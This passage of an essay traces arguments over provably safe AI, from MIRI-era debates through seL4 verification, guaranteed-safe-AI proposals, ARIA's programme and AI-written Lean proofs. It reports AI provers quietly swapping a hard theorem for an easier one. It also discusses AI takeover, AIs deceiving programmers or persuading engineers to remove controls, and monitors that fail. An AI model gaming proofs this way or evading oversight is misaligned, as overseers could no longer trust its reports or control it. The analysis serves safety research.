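3. Once AI reaches a certain level, a hard takeoff is fairly likely, and people will have little hope of stopping it.
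4. A hard takeoff that does not begin with a provably Friendly design is highly likely to produce an AI that doesn't respect people's right to exist.

Goertzel agreed that the argument made sense if the premises were true. He found the first reasonably plausible and was much more doubtful about the rest. He considered human values fairly robust because they had changed over the centuries and already took many forms. He thought a hard takeoff was possible, but very unlikely until an AI had obviously shown the general intelligence of a very clever person, and he expected progress to that point to be fairly gradual. He had no strong opinion on the fourth premise, and thought the outcome would depend on features of the AI that researchers still had to identify by experimenting with early systems.

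His main complaint was that the institute had shown only that something scary was possible, not that it was likely. The structure of the argument supports him, because its conclusion depends on four premises all being true. If each has a 60 per cent chance of being true, assuming the ones before it are, the chance that all four are true is only 13 per cent (0.6^4), which is far from "highly likely". But that is still a much larger risk of extinction than anyone would accept from a power station or a vaccine, so his objection weakens the institute's prediction more than its case for precautions.

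There was a separate argument about the first premise. Goertzel told Anna Salamon of the institute that the odds against a random mind were irrelevant, because nobody was proposing to build one. Kaj Sotala quoted this exchange at the start of *Concepts are Difficult, and Unfriendliness is the Default*, a draft reply whose title gives his thesis. Goertzel was right that developers choose their designs, but Yudkowsky's example of the 15 pictures was meant for this case, in which programmers choose the training examples carefully and the AI still learns the wrong rule.

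In *Muehlhauser-Goertzel Dialogue, Part 1* (2012), Goertzel and Luke Muehlhauser, then the institute's executive director, began by agreeing that humanity was on a risky course. But Goertzel had argued in his post that people might not survive the century's other dangerous technologies without help from advanced AI, and that delaying it would mean losing lives it could have saved.

He wanted developers to build early systems such as artificial toddlers, assistants for scientists, video-game characters and robot maids. They would study how these systems thought and how ethically they behaved, and gradually arrive at a theory. Humanity would then decide together what to do next, such as building a superhuman AI, pausing, or building an "AGI Nanny" to watch over people and keep dangerous technologies in check. AI companies have in effect built the early systems, but no collective decision has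 followed.

The plan works only if early systems don't take off unexpectedly and their behaviour indicates how later ones will behave. Goertzel acknowledged that anyone who accepted the Scary Idea would find his plan too dangerous to start. The two sides therefore disagreed mostly about takeoff, as Hanson and Yudkowsky had, and much less about mathematics.

### Three obstacles to a proof

Goertzel also doubted that provably safe AI was feasible. He developed this objection with Joel Pitt, a colleague at his company Novamente. Their paper *Nine Ways to Bias Open-Source AGI Toward Friendliness* (2012) listed three "possibly insurmountable" challenges.

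The proof would probably need dramatic advances in several branches of mathematics. The Löbian obstacle, which Yudkowsky and Herreshoff described in 2013, supports this. AI systems now write long proofs, so finding a proof is much less of a problem than it was in 2012. But as Demski found, people still have to decide what to prove.

The designers would also have to turn "Friendliness" into a formal goal. Goertzel and Pitt discussed Yudkowsky's proposal of coherent extrapolated volition, which is roughly what people would agree on wanting if they were at their best. In their example, Bob Jones often feels a strong desire to kill all Martians but deeply aspires to be non-violent. Yudkowsky's method would exclude the desire because Bob aspires to non-violence. Goertzel's alternative, coherent aggregated volition, is a compact and consistent set of values close to those people actually hold.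 It would exclude the desire because few people share it.

The two methods give the same result for Bob, but they might give different results for a world in which nearly everybody hated Martians and was ashamed of it. Proving that an AI follows one method would not show that it follows the other, and nobody can determine mathematically which method deserves the name "Friendly".

The third obstacle was that a proof might depend on facts about the physical environment. Somebody would then have to formalise those facts too, and physicists don't have a complete and consistent theory. In his 2010 post Goertzel had added that a revision of physics might make the proof irrelevant, and that nobody could prove that aliens were not waiting to eat us once we became clever enough.

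Yudkowsky had already given up trying to prove what effects an AI would have on the outside world. A proof that an AI will keep the same criterion for choosing actions after rewriting its own code requires assumptions about the chip it runs on, but not about outside influences such as aliens. The objection about formalising Friendliness is harder to avoid, because somebody has to specify the goal formally before the AI first rewrites itself.

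Goertzel's 2010 post also raises an objection about the structure of minds. He strongly suspected, from his own work and from neuroscience, that any system with a high level of general intelligence and a realistic amount of computing power would be unpredictable to some fundamental degree. He had sketched a design called GOLEM as a possible path to provable safety, but it was too inefficient to build. The AI systems built since then fit his suspicion well, because nobody can work out what a large neural network will do without running it. The tiling work deliberately tried to allow for such unpredictability.

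Goertzel and Pitt wrote that they would love to be wrong about this, but meanwhile they aimed for AIs that were "significantly more likely than not" to be Friendly. Their nine suggestions included teaching an AI ethics in stages, as one teaches a child, and keeping the early stages of self-improvement slow, with many people involved. They also suggested developing stable, hierarchical goal systems, which shares the institute's aim of goal stability but doesn't require proof.

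### An airtight argument that nobody has tested

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, published a long critique of the institute in May 2012. *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute Objection 1* reproduces the part about Friendliness. Karnofsky imagined that the institute had built a superintelligence and believed it had an airtight formal argument that the machine's goals were Friendly, and that 100 of the world's most capable experts had checked the argument. He put the chance of a disastrous outcome at more than 90 per cent if the institute then switched the machine on.

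He admitted that he had no tight argument for this figure. He illustrated his thinking with a quotation from Wei Dai, who feared that people would prove a design safe and then discover a mistake in the proof or in its formal definition of safety. Dai wrote that this happens a lot in cryptography. The 100 experts would provide some protection against a faulty step in the proof, but much less against a faulty definition, because they might all overlook the same possibility. Cryptographers usually discover such oversights when somebody attacks the system.

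Yudkowsky's published reply mainly addressed another part of the critique, Karnofsky's recommendation to build AI "tools" that would give advice instead of acting. The two disagreed less about proof than it appeared, since Yudkowsky also thought the main danger was proving the wrong thing. He concluded that the theory had to be much better before anybody relied on it, while Karnofsky concluded that nobody should rely on such a theory at all.

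Karnofsky's objection is strong against launching an AI because of a proof alone. It is less useful as an argument for testing instead, because the machine in his example fails only after people can no longer correct it, and no earlier test reproduces that condition.

### Fox and Sotala on imperfect safety

Joshua Fox and Kaj Sotala were sympathetic to the institute and wanted it to have a second plan. In *Evaluating the feasibility of SI's plan* they agreed with Legg that a team willing to use imperfect methods would beat one that relied on pure theory. They thought the institute's strategy made sense only if a hard takeoff was certain to follow the first general AI, and that nobody knew that it would. They also argued that programmers would make compromises in building even a design with a complete theory behind it. The finished machine would not be provably Friendly, so it would need the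 same rough protections as any other.

They compared a 10 per cent chance of complete safety with a 40 per cent chance of achieving measures that were 40 per cent likely to keep people safe. The second plan has a 16 per cent chance of success overall (0.4 × 0.4), which is better than 10. Yudkowsky disputed the second 40 per cent, replying that small risks accumulate over repeated self-modifications. If the measures have almost no chance of keeping people safe from an AI that rewrites itself a billion times, the second plan is worth almost nothing, however easy it is to carry out. He added that he had met many people who thought their ideas were 40 per cent likely to work when he knew the ideas had no chance. He advised isolating one part of the problem and asking how to solve it "and know that you've solved it".

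Fox and Sotala had anticipated some of this when they wrote that if someone intuitively puts a probability at 99 per cent, the real figure is more like 70. Yudkowsky's near-certainty that every rough method would fail was also partly intuitive, since his arithmetic applies only to methods with a constant error rate.

Commenters then discussed what should happen if a proof turned out to be wrong. One recommended several layers of security, each of them fallible. If an AI had to get past three independent safeguards that each stopped it nine times in ten, it would succeed only once in a thousand attempts. Another expected a superhuman AI to find a weakness shared by all the layers that no human had thought of. If there were a 5 per cent chance of such a weakness, the risk would be at least 5 per cent, however many layers the designers added. The first commenter objected that treating such a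 weakness as virtually certain meant crediting the AI with magical powers.

Yudkowsky accepted safeguards of this kind, but only as a warning. If a tripwire detected an AI beginning to look for ways to deceive its programmers, for instance, he thought they should abandon the whole approach. He considered it suicidal to correct the fault and declare the AI back on track. He didn't explain this at length, but suppose an AI has ten faults and the tripwire can detect eight of them. Programmers who fix each fault that sets it off will end up with an AI that no longer triggers the tripwire but still has two faults.

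He also pointed out that the tripwire has to survive the AI's self-modifications. The AI must therefore prefer that people suspend and examine it when the alarm goes off, even though carrying on would better serve its other goals. He called this a hard open problem. So even the fallback depended on the kind of theory that Fox and Sotala had hoped to do without.

Fox accepted proof as an aim and seems to have objected only to relying on it. Yampolskiy and Fox (2014), in *Safety engineering for artificial general intelligence*, challenged researchers to develop systems with human-friendly values that they "provably retain, even under recursive self-improvement".

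### Muehlhauser's lessons from cryptography

In a 2013 essay for MIRI, Muehlhauser explained what the organization expected from proof. He agreed with much of what Dai and Karnofsky had said and also took his examples from cryptography, where "provably secure" had become a selling point.

His main example was an encryption scheme that Michael Rabin published in 1979. In its simplest form, the owner chooses two large secret primes and publishes their product, n. To send a number m as a message, the sender squares it, divides the result by n and sends the remainder. The owner can recover the message because knowing the two primes makes it easy to find square roots of such remainders.

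Rabin proved that reading the messages without the primes is as hard as factoring n. Suppose an eavesdropper had a machine that found these square roots. She could choose any number x, square it and give the machine the remainder after division by n. That remainder normally has four square roots, and nothing in it indicates which one she chose. Half the time the machine will return a root y that is neither x nor n − x, and then y − x shares a factor with n. If n is 77, for example, she might choose 10, since 100 leaves a remainder of 23. The machine might return 45, whose square also leaves 23. The difference is 35, which shares the factor 7 with 77. Anyone who could read the messages could therefore factor n, which is widely believed to be hard when n is large.

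Muehlhauser's first point was that a security proof in cryptography shows only that breaking the system would also solve some other problem, which cryptographers all believe is difficult but nobody has proved to be.

His second point was that the formal requirement may leave out something an attacker can do. Ron Rivest soon noticed that an attacker could break Rabin's scheme by tricking the owner into decrypting a message of the attacker's choice. The owner then does the work of the imaginary machine. The attacker sends 23, gets back 45, and can factor n. The argument that makes the scheme secure against an eavesdropper therefore also shows how to break it. Rabin's proof was correct, but it covered only attackers who listen. In 1998 Daniel Bleichenbacher similarly broke an early version of RSA, a widely used system, by using the error messages it returned after failed attacks.

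Muehlhauser concluded that no system can be provably secure in the strongest sense, because nobody can be completely certain that the formal requirements are right or that the proof contains no error. Both problems apply to Friendliness. He expected the first to be greater for Friendliness than for cryptography, because specifying Friendliness takes a great deal of philosophy, and people are bad at philosophy. Proofs were meant to complement testing and to give more confidence than people could otherwise have.

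He then summarised the institute's message in two claims, that a design proved correct "might work" and that one without a proof "definitely won't work". The first claim is modest, but nothing in the essay supports the second. A proof lets people know that a multiplier gives the right answers, but the multiplier would give the same answers without it. To defend the second claim, Muehlhauser would have had to show that designers who work without a proof practically always make a fatal mistake. The arithmetic of repeated self-modification makes this plausible for some methods, but not for all.

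### What "provably Friendly" meant

Muehlhauser wrote that MIRI's staff tried to avoid the phrase "provably Friendly" because people often took it for a promise of certainty. He had not found Yudkowsky using it. A year later he added some similar phrases of Yudkowsky's that a reader had sent him. In October 2008 Yudkowsky had written of a "provably correct Friendly AI" without explaining the term. That December he wrote that programmers should create a mind capable of "provably correct or provably noncatastrophic self-modifications", and that he could see no other way to aim precisely enough.

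His fullest account was much older. In January 2005, in his technical definition of Friendliness, Yudkowsky wrote that he wanted a model of the AI that gave practically all its probability to Friendly outcomes, on the assumption that the chips worked as their designers said. Engineers could calculate the chance of hardware errors and design the system to survive them. The core of the definition was an invariant, a property that a self-improving AI provably keeps, as the multiplier keeps T + A × B. He immediately warned that somebody might choose the wrong invariant and end up having "proved something unhelpful". He divided the work into four problems:

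1. Find a class of invariants that a self-improving AI could provably keep.
2. Design an AI that proves it will keep a given one.
3. Find a reliable way to translate what people intend into an invariant.
4. Intend something good.

For the third problem, he hoped that the AI would examine how its programmers had arrived at their specification and report anything a person would call a mistake. He suggested that this check might give perhaps 90 per cent confidence, less than the near-certainty possible for transistors. If the specification has a 90 per cent chance of matching what people meant, the chance that the AI does what they meant by following it is at most 90 per cent, however good the other proofs are.

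Critics who assumed that the institute was promising certainty were therefore attacking a claim its main theorist had disclaimed before any of them wrote. This answers the objections about aliens and revisions to physics. The misreading was understandable, though, because Yudkowsky still referred to Friendly outcomes in his 2005 definition and only later narrowed the aim to the AI's internal criterion for choosing actions. Some of the institute's supporters also held the stronger view. Goertzel quoted one who had told him that proceeding without being 100 per cent sure of an AI's safety amounted to "committing the Holocaust".

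Goertzel had read the institute correctly on the central point. He described it as believing that an AI without a proof would very probably kill everyone, and three years later the institute's director wrote that such an AI definitely wouldn't work. The institute claimed that proof was necessary to make an AI safe, though never that it was sufficient, and its critics were entitled to ask for an argument.

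The objections that remain after the clarification mostly concern the third and fourth problems. Goertzel and Pitt's doubts about formalising Friendliness, Karnofsky's fear of a faulty definition and Muehlhauser's remark about philosophy all concern these problems. The institute's published mathematics, including its work on tiling agents, mostly addressed the first two. Its later *MIRI Technical Research Agenda* explained that the search for an agent that reliably pursues its objectives offered the most questions researchers could work on at the time. Such an agent "can at least be aligned with some end goal". In the agenda, the institute sought "a solid formal understanding" of why people's confidence in a system was justified, and no longer a proof of Friendliness.

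## Verified software and guaranteed safe AI

MIRI's researchers never proved anything about a working machine, but other computer scientists did. Chip makers began proving parts of their processors correct in the 1990s, and in 2009 a team in Sydney finished a correctness proof for the seL4 operating-system kernel. Since 2023 several AI researchers have argued that proofs of this kind could keep powerful AI safe. They mostly want to prove things about the barriers around an AI rather than its goals.

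### The seL4 kernel

A kernel is the core of an operating system. It controls which programs can use which memory and devices, so a single mistake in it can expose everything on the computer. The seL4 kernel is unusually small, with 8,700 lines of C and 600 of assembly language. Gerwin Klein and his colleagues wrote about 200,000 lines of proof for it, or about 23 for every line of C.

Their specification describes how the kernel should respond to each possible request. For example, if a program asks to write to memory it has no permission to use, the kernel should return an error and change nothing else. The team proved that the C code does only what the specification allows, whatever requests arrive, in whatever order. When they compared the code with a detailed version of the specification, they found 160 bugs. Testing, early use and automatic code analysis had caught only 16 of these.

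Estimates of the effort range from about 20 person-years to 27, the figure in *From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone* (Ammann, 2026). The higher estimate works out to about 340 verified lines per person-year. At that rate, verifying the Linux kernel, which has more than 30 million lines, would take nearly 90,000 person-years. Reusing tools that took up much of the original effort would lower that figure, but Linux would take more work per line because nobody designed it to be easy to verify.

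The 2009 proof assumed that several things worked correctly, including the compiler, the assembly code, the start-up code and the hardware. Later proofs removed the need to trust the compiler on some processors. Others showed that the kernel keeps programs from altering or learning each other's data without permission. But each new processor or feature requires new proofs. Proofcraft (2026), a company that maintains the kernel's proofs, proved the code correct on 64-bit Arm processors in 2024 but completed the confidentiality proof for them only in August 2026. In June 2026 it verified a version for systems such as cars, where critical and less critical programs share a computer. That proof covers RISC-V processors, and the company still has to extend it to Arm.

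The kernel has also done well in use. Between 2012 and 2017 the American defence research agency DARPA paid for verified flight software, including some for a manned helicopter. Ammann reports that expert attackers could not break it. The attack was a test, and it supplied evidence that the proofs could not, because the attackers could look for anything the proofs had left out.

### The fine print

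In November 2012 a team that included Toby Murray finished proving that the seL4 kernel stops programs from passing each other information through stored data. The proof took 3.5 person-years. The team warned that the proof might miss any part of a processor that the kernel never reads. *BP: Formal Proofs, the Fine Print and Side Effects* (Murray and van Oorschot, 2018) recounts how Anna Lyons found such a part within a month. The processor recorded whether a program had reserved a location in memory, and the kernel did not clear this record when it switched to another program. One program could have used the record to signal to the next. The proof contained no error, but the team's model of the processor did not include the record.

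Murray and van Oorschot argue that a proof is always about a model, and that only observation can show whether a real machine behaves like the model. For example, proofs about software usually assume that a memory cell changes only when something writes to it. In a "row-hammer" attack, a program accesses some cells so often that neighbouring cells change. A proof that relies on the assumption is still valid, but it doesn't describe a computer on which the attack works.

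They still think proofs are valuable, partly because a proof narrows down where people need to look for flaws. Klein told a general audience in 2009 that the seL4 proof took 7,500 lines of C "out of the equation", so that an attacker or an auditor could concentrate on the assumptions. Writing a proof also forces people to understand their own system. After the discovery of the uncleared note, researchers used further proofs to search a detailed model of the processor for anything similar.

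Testing depends on an assumption too. Fuzzing, a common method, runs a program on huge numbers of random inputs and checks for memory errors. Murray and van Oorschot point out that this guarantees safety only if the program, once in use, never reaches a state that it didn't reach during the tests. That assumption is almost certainly false for any substantial program. The assumptions behind a proof could at least be true, though it can be very hard to judge how likely that is.

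Changing a system so that it can be proved secure can also make it worse. The 2012 theorem applies only if seL4 does not let devices interrupt programs, so the programs have to keep checking whether a device needs attention. Until 2026 the kernel's security proofs also required a timetable that gave each group of programs fixed turns for as long as the machine ran. Proofcraft has since proved a more flexible version correct. Researchers studying WireGuard, a system for private internet connections, added a message to it so that they could analyse it with standard techniques, and outsiders could not tell from their proof whether the original version was secure. A change made for a proof might even introduce a weakness that the proof cannot detect. Murray and his colleagues suspected that seL4's fixed timetable did this by letting programs signal through timing.

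Few people read the assumptions behind the seL4 proofs. In February 2018, Google listed more than 8,300 pages that mentioned seL4 alongside words like "unhackable" or "bug free", although the project's FAQ explains why the proofs don't guarantee this. Even Benjamin Pierce, a leading expert on this kind of proof, needed about a week to understand the main theorem well enough to teach it.

### Guaranteed safe AI

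Max Tegmark, a physicist at MIT, and the computer scientist Steve Omohundro revived the demand for proof in *Provably safe systems: the only path to controllable AGI* (2023). They wanted AI systems that provably meet requirements set by people. Secure hardware would run a program only if it came with a proof that it obeyed the rules. Neural networks would still learn useful methods, but other AI tools would then work out what a network had learned and rewrite it as ordinary code, which a prover can handle. If this worked, nobody would have to prove things directly about the learned connections that make up most of an AI's mind. The plan assumes that everything useful in a large network can be turned into orderly code, which nobody knows to be true.

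*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), by David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse and colleagues, including Tegmark and Omohundro, proposes a more general scheme with three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the AI's actions affect its surroundings. A safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier then produces a checkable certificate that the AI meets the specification as long as the world behaves like the model. The certificate may put an upper limit on the probability of harm instead of ruling harm out.

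The dam with the small safety controller from the previous section shows how the parts fit together. Suppose its reservoir holds 100 units of water.

- **World model:** at most 4 units flow in during any hour, and the spillway, when open, lets out 5.
- **Specification:** the reservoir never overflows.
- **System to verify:** an AI sets the gates so as to generate as much electricity as possible. The controller checks the level every hour and opens the spillway for the next hour if the level is 95 or more, whatever the AI wants.

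The verifier has to show that a reservoir whose level starts below 99 stays below 99. If the level is below 95 at one check, at most 4 units can arrive before the next, so it stays below 99. If the level is between 95 and 99, the spillway lets out more water than comes in, so the level falls. The AI's gates can only let out more water. The reservoir therefore never overflows.

In effect, the proof draws a line at 99 through all possible situations, with the dangerous ones on the far side, and shows that no step crosses it. For a neural network that controls a power grid, nobody could draw such a line by hand. Ammann, in *Safeguarded AI*, suggests training a second network to draw it. Finding the line may be very difficult, but checking a proposed line is much easier, and a small trusted program could do that.

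This is nearly the reverse of what the Singularity Institute had hoped to prove. Yudkowsky had given up on guaranteeing the effects of an AI's actions and wanted a guarantee about its criterion for choosing them. Dalrymple and colleagues want to guarantee the effects, whatever criterion the AI uses. An advantage of their approach is that the AI never has to prove that its successors are safe. The same verifier checks the AI before and after a rewrite, so the Löbian obstacle doesn't arise unless people also let the AI replace the verifier.

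But the guarantee holds only while the AI acts through the channel that the verifier controls. Tegmark and Omohundro argued that no machine, however intelligent, can do what is provably impossible. This is true of the dam's AI and the water level in the model, but unless the model includes engineers, the proof does not cover whether the AI could persuade one to disconnect the controller. Yudkowsky wanted stable goals because he expected a superintelligence to find ways around its barriers.

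The specification can also fail to rule out harm. An AI could flood the valley by opening every gate at once, and the certificate would still be valid because the reservoir would not have overflowed.

### Dickson's objections and Omohundro's replies

Andrew Dickson criticized these proposals in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024). He argued that proofs give strong guarantees about systems of symbols, such as programs, but not about the physical world, because physics, chemistry and biology have no complete set of symbolic rules for a proof to use. He also argued that the threats that worry people most involve systems far too complex to model, and that nobody could measure their starting conditions accurately enough. Engineers rarely used formal verification, he noted, even for ordinary software.

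One of his examples was a machine that synthesises DNA, which people would like to prove will never produce anything harmful. Its maker could prove that it refuses any sequence on a list of known dangerous ones. That is a statement about symbols, no harder to prove than many facts about seL4. But there are 4^200, or about 10^120, possible sequences of just 200 letters, and an AI might design a harmful one that resembles nothing on the list. Proving that every sequence the machine accepts is harmless would require a model of what any stretch of DNA might do inside a human body.

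Omohundro replied that physicists already have a complete theory of everything in ordinary experience, the Standard Model of particle physics together with general relativity. Each branch of engineering also has formal models, which researchers were beginning to translate into Lean. This is a weak answer for DNA because, even if the laws are complete, nobody can calculate the behaviour of a body from them. A critic in the same discussion pointed out that scientists don't predict in detail how water freezes from quantum field theory alone, but combine theory with measurements of water. A proof about the effects of DNA would similarly have to rely on biologists' measurements, and it would be only as good as those measurements.

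Another reader gave an example from software. A programmer might prove that a program never turns on two motors in opposite directions, because this depends only on the program. But to prove that the program will never set off an unknown fault in somebody else's database server through normal requests, the programmer would need a description of every machine the program might ever contact, including faults that nobody has found. DNA in a human body is like the second case, except that people understand the body much less well than a database.

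Omohundro was more persuasive about design. He agreed that the limited use of formal verification was some evidence of its difficulty, but answered, as Yudkowsky had in 2006, that engineers can design new systems with verification in mind. His aim was also narrower than his critics had thought. He mainly wanted to protect infrastructure against attacks by AI, using software with no security holes and hardware that leaked no secrets. Secure hardware could also limit an AI's computing power and its ability to copy itself.

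The two positions are compatible on this narrower aim. A manufacturer could prove that its DNA machine makes only sequences that a screening laboratory has approved, and that nobody can forge an approval. The laboratory would still have to use experiment and judgement to decide which sequences are safe.

A gap in the world model can be fatal even where the physics is simple. In 1963 a mountainside slid into the reservoir behind the Vajont dam in Italy and pushed a huge wave over the top. About 2,000 people died, although the dam stayed standing. The dam model described above assumes that water arrives only as inflow, at no more than 4 units an hour. If there were a 1 per cent chance that the model had left out something like a landslide, the real risk could be far higher than the certified one in a million.

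A reader also asked what would happen if a hostile AI built its own infrastructure in secret. Omohundro agreed that this could be a huge problem. His final arrangement would require every AI to run on a single proven infrastructure, and he thought the period before that was the most dangerous. So his plan, like the Singularity Institute's, depends on everybody else waiting or joining in.

### The British programme

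Dalrymple had meanwhile taken the idea to ARIA, the British government's Advanced Research and Invention Agency. Dalrymple (2023) proposed combining scientific world models with mathematical proofs, and in 2024 the agency launched a programme called Safeguarded AI. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* puts the programme's budget at £59 million. The original plan was to build a "gatekeeper", an AI system that would approve another AI's decisions only with a guarantee of safety, and to try it on problems such as running electricity networks and clinical trials. Success was supposed to help persuade the world that powerful AI should operate only behind gatekeepers.

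The programme gave up most of this plan within two years. In November 2025 it cancelled an £18 million project to develop the machine learning that a gatekeeper would need. Dalrymple explained in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that general AI models had improved faster than he expected and would probably acquire the necessary abilities anyway. He would more likely than not have funded none of the applicants. The agency also dropped a planned round of funding for physical systems such as power grids, and moved the money and attention to software tools and cybersecurity.

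The reasons for this second change matter more for the argument about proof. The programme had hoped that companies might not make high-risk AI openly available, leaving room for a safer way of using it, but ARIA writes that events proved this wrong. Ammann, who had succeeded Dalrymple as director, wrote in her May 2026 statement of the new plan that timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely. The programme would therefore try to make society more resilient instead. Legg had warned in 2008 that whoever built AI first would probably not wait for a proof. The gatekeeper plan met the same difficulty, because gatekeepers cannot protect people from AIs deployed without them.

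In August 2026 ARIA reorganised its research and merged Mathematics for Safe AI, the wider area that Dalrymple had founded, into an area called Trust Everything, Everywhere. The agency said this did not affect existing funding. Safeguarded AI continues and is due to end in late 2027.

ARIA now funds eight cybersecurity projects with a total of £22 million. Their targets range from containing AI agents to protecting code on millions of Android phones. In its call for proposals for *Safeguarded AI*, the agency asks teams to work in eight-week cycles and state their assumptions clearly, and a separate team then attacks what they have built. This is a sensible response to the fine print Murray and van Oorschot describe, since attackers are good at finding false assumptions. By early December 2026, the agency had not announced a verified system from any of the projects.

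The programme's earlier work has produced mathematics and some modelling. One team interviewed more than 80 people in the pharmaceutical industry and built mathematical models of how medicines get from factories to patients. ARIA's *Funded projects* lists about two dozen theoretical projects, several of which have finished. Many are in category theory, a branch of mathematics that studies how structures fit together. The American company Galois is using ARIA funding to develop a benchmark for finding where AI systems go wrong when they reason formally about code. None of this work provides a guarantee for an advanced AI, and that is no longer a goal of the new plan.

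Other researchers have also come to see proof mainly as a way to secure the computers around an AI. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, ranks formal verification ninth in importance. It warns that AI agents may try to exploit weaknesses in the systems they run on, and recommends proofs for as many of those systems as possible, while accepting that some risks will remain.

### Proofs written by AI

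Omohundro had told Dickson that he expected AI to prove theorems as well as people with doctorates by 2026, and that this would change what was practical. He was right. Ammann reports that on a 2025 test of more than 12,000 specifications, ordinary AI models wrote verified programs for 82 per cent in one proof language, but only 44 and 27 per cent in two others. By 2026 the models were working on a much larger scale.

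In September 2026 Anthropic announced that its model Claude had translated the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into Lean. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *A famous 129-page proof became 13 million lines of code* that this took 11 days and little human guidance, though mathematicians had expected it to take years. In November OpenAI released an AI-written disproof of the polynomial Hirsch conjecture, which said that a fairly short path along the edges joins any two corners of a many-dimensional polyhedron. Lean has also checked this disproof, which Gil Kalai (2026) discusses in *The Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture Is False*.

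The same methods work on software. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a project with the company Theorem in which Claude proved security properties of 123 widely used open-source libraries. The proofs total 180 million lines (Smith, 2026, *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs*), 900 times the length of the original seL4 proof.

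The researchers began with existing fuzzing tests, which had run random inputs through these libraries for years. They automatically turned each test into a specification, replacing "no memory error occurred on the inputs we tried" with "no memory error occurs on any input up to 64 megabytes". The number of such inputs has more than 160 million digits. The Russian news site OpenNET reports in *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) that Claude found and repaired hundreds of faults that the fuzzing had missed. One of them let certain inputs overflow a buffer in libexpat, a library that many programs use to read structured text.

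This strongly supports Dijkstra's old point about testing, since the libraries had been tested far more than most software and still had hundreds of faults. However, the proofs cover only the libraries as compiled for RISC-V processors, which almost no laptops or phones use, and most of the proofs show only that the code handles memory safely, not that it gives the right answers.

Proof has also become cheap enough for individuals to use. *AI with Authority, from Application to Silicon* (2026) describes how one person, using ordinary AI subscriptions, took five weeks to build a complete system, from the application down to a chip design ready for manufacture, with some verification at every layer. He is a specialist in formal methods and does not suggest that just anybody could repeat the work. But he concluded that verification had become a saving, because it let people use code that AI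 produced faster than anyone could read it.

If these trends continue, Yudkowsky's 2005 worry that no algorithm could prove a processor correct without people choosing the lemmas will matter much less, because an AI can now choose many of the lemmas itself. That removes one practical objection to his plan for self-modification, but nobody can find a learned system's goals in its code and write down what has to stay the same when it modifies itself.

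### Stating the right theorem

Lean has checked all 13 million lines of Claude's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, so someone who wants to rely on the proof doesn't have to read them. They only need to confirm that the final statement says that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy a^n + b^n = c^n when n is a whole number greater than 2, and that its terms have their usual definitions. Mathematicians had agreed on that statement for centuries. The theorems about memory errors were almost as easy to state, since "never use memory that isn't yours" means much the same for every program.

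Deciding what to prove gets harder when a program has a specific purpose. Early in 2026 a team used AI to rewrite zlib, a very common file compression library, in Lean. They proved that compressing a file and then decompressing it gives back exactly the original. This property is important, but a program that left the file unchanged would have it too. To rule that out, the team would have to specify more about what compression is. Claude had a better target with the Linux kernel's version of zlib, because it could prove that the code followed the detailed standard engineers had published for the format.

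An AI may also change the statement it was asked to prove. In January 2026 Derek Jones warned a mailing list on safety-critical systems that an AI that cannot prove a statement sometimes rewrites it as an easier one and proves that, without ever showing that the two are equivalent. He considered this kind of error particularly insidious. *Bugs in LLM generated proofs* (Thomas, 2026) quotes the warning and adds Alan Turing's remark that a machine expected to be infallible cannot also be intelligent.

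In the multiplier example, an AI might have to prove that the circuit always returns the product of a and b. If it also wrote the definitions, it could define "product" as whatever the circuit returns. The theorem would then mean only that the circuit returns what it returns, and the checker would accept it. Somebody who read only the theorem's name and saw that the proof had passed Lean's check would notice nothing wrong.

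Jones's message linked to an essay, *Lies, Damned Lies, and Proofs*, which complains that many enthusiasts assume formal work cannot be sloppy. The essay also explains part of the temptation to be sloppy. Programmers repairing a program often change slightly what it is supposed to do, and usually nobody minds. But someone repairing a proof can't change the theorem, so if the theorem is false, no repair will work.

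People can prevent this trick by writing the statement and its definitions themselves and not letting the AI change them. This works well for a famous conjecture, but the specification for a large piece of software may be thousands of lines long, and people will want AI to write that too. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of 38 studies, found that when AI systems translate ordinary language into formal specifications, they usually get the grammar right but often get the meaning wrong. A proof that software meets such a specification could give false assurance.

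Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, describe a successful case with the same weakness. Boris Cherny of Anthropic had Claude write a formal description of part of the company's software, and a couple of short prompts led to 16 sets of corrections. The faults were real, so it did not matter much whether the formal description was perfect. Tolmach and Klaus point out that finding faults this way does not answer the question "is this code correct?" For that, somebody has to know that the description matches what people want. Ammann likewise expects trust to concentrate in specifications and assumptions as AI takes over the proving, and part of her programme is about helping people examine them.

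Even when a theorem is correct, people still have to judge what it means in practice. At the end of November 2026, Anthropic published results by Claude on lattice cryptography, which is supposed to withstand attacks by quantum computers. *AI "encryption-breaking" discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* (2026), from the news site The Record, reports that Lean had checked the proofs. The main result is a faster quantum method for solving certain lattice problems. Lean could confirm that the method works, but a panel of cryptographers had to judge whether it endangers anybody's data. The panel concluded that the method does not break the current American standards. The result also supports Muehlhauser's warning that security proofs rest on problems that people only believe to be hard.

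For AI agents, the difficulty may be choosing what to verify. The survey *Toward Safe LLM Agents* describes a study of agents that carry out transactions for customers, in which a monitor blocked most of the individually unsafe actions but tasks still did not reliably end safely. An agent moving a flight to another day, for example, might cancel the old booking before the monitor blocks it from charging the customer's card for the new one. The customer would then have no flight, even though each of the monitor's decisions may have been correct.

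## Testing frontier models in 2025 and 2026

By the autumn of 2026, Claude had proved security properties of 123 software libraries, but no comparable proof existed for Claude itself. Anthropic decides whether to release a new model based on tests of its behavior and some inspection of its internals, and OpenAI does much the same. Yudkowsky had called this kind of evidence insufficient long before such models existed.

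### How companies decide on a release

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and OpenAI's Preparedness Framework describe dangerous abilities and set thresholds for them. A model that reaches a threshold may still be released. GPT-6 Astra, which came out in September 2026, was OpenAI's first model to reach the "Critical" threshold for hacking. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step, so the company strengthened the protections around it.

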